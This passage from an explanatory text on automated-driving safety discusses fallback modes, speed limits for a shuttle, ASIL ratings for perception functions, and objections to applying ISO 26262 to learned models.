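When a monitor raises an alarm, the shuttle has to reach a safe state by itself. Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, distinguish detecting that the system no longer performs normally from continuing in a degraded mode with tighter limits. For the shuttle, the degraded mode could mean driving at walking pace to the next stop. A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. Werling and colleagues describe a car that is meant to brake to a halt when its steering control fails, but the road is so slippery that the brakes hardly work either.

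If an auditor still finds the evidence too weak, the fifth step is to restrict how the shuttle is used. Lowering the speed helps most. If the shuttle brakes at 3 metres per second squared after 0.3 seconds, it needs 14 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 7 metres from 20 km/h. By the injury formula in the section on audits, the same reduction in speed lowers the chance that a collision at full speed causes a serious injury from 32 to 17 per cent. The operator could also ask the town to remove the parking spaces next to crossings, so that fewer people step out from behind parked cars.

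| Function and vehicle | Level | What limits the harm | Extra security tests | In unfamiliar conditions | Hardest claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, assistant | C for false braking, B for missed vehicles | The driver, for missed vehicles | Projected phantoms | Warn the driver | False braking is rare |
| Collision avoidance, shuttle | D for missed pedestrians, C for false braking | Three sensors, low speed | Phantoms, hidden obstacles | Slow down or stop | Missed pedestrians are very rare |
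| Lane keeping, assistant | D for steering too much, B for too little | Steering limiter, attentive driver | False lines | Hand over | The driver stays attentive |
| Lane keeping, shuttle | D | Surveyed map, low speed | False lines, falsified position | Slow down or stop | Map and camera don't fail together |
| Road user detection, assistant | C, inherited | The driver, for missed vehicles | Phantoms | Warn the driver | False detections are rare |
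| Road user detection, shuttle | D, inherited | Three sensors, low speed | Phantoms, patterns that hide people | Treat unknown objects as obstacles | Sensors rarely miss the same person |

Removing the driver raises the detector by only one letter, but missed detections replace false ones as the error that matters most.

### Objections to the procedure

The ratings still depend on judgement, and two engineers may disagree on whether a hazard is "normally" or "simply" controllable. No procedure can prevent such disagreements, but this one makes it easier to see which of them matter. If attacks on lane keeping are "medium" rather than "simple", the manufacturer runs fewer security tests and nothing else changes. If drivers correct a drifting car less reliably than assumed, the rating for steering too little goes from B to C. The manufacturer should therefore fund research on how attentive drivers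 are before research on the attack rating.

A related weakness is that engineers rate hazards one at a time. Werling and colleagues note that ISO 26262 applies the same standard to each hazard however many there are, whereas the people in the car face the combined risk from all of them. A developer also needs a risk limit for the whole vehicle and has to divide it among the hazards.

A more serious objection is that the ASIL scale was not made for learned models. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes engineers can specify everything a component should do, which they can't for perception. Werling and colleagues add that the standard calls for developers to fix every error they find, but a detector will always have some errors left. Even ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't vary its methods with the integrity level,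 so engineers have no official list of what to do differently when training a network to ASIL D rather than ASIL B.

This objection is correct, so the ASIL can determine only how carefully engineers must develop the ordinary software and hardware around the network. For the network's own errors, they need a numerical limit, such as one missed pedestrian in 10,000. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, already sets such limits for each of its levels. The strictest level allows a safety function to fail in between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the cases in which it is needed. Werling and colleagues would like a similar table for cars. It could be added when ISO 26262 is revised, since ISO (2018) lists the part containing the decomposition rules as due for revision.

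The last objection is that strict levels for components draw effort away from the vehicle as a whole. Troubitsyna and colleagues consider a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction in terms, because only a system can be safe or unsafe. They want developers to attach metrics to requirements instead of components. The procedure partly does this by starting with the harm the vehicle can do, but a team told to bring its detector up to ASIL D will naturally look for the solution in the detector.

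The solution may lie in how the car drives. In a simulation by Werling and colleagues, the scene with the partly blocked lane alone caused about seven times as many severe injuries as the car was allowed to cause in total. High speed was the main reason, partly because the sensors' filters against false detections delayed braking. Weaker filters would have caused more false braking, and a lower speed limit for the whole system would have made it unavailable too often. The team noticed that vehicles usually block a lane when the traffic next to it is jammed, so they limited how much faster the car could drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane. This reduced the risk to the permitted level without any change to the detectors.
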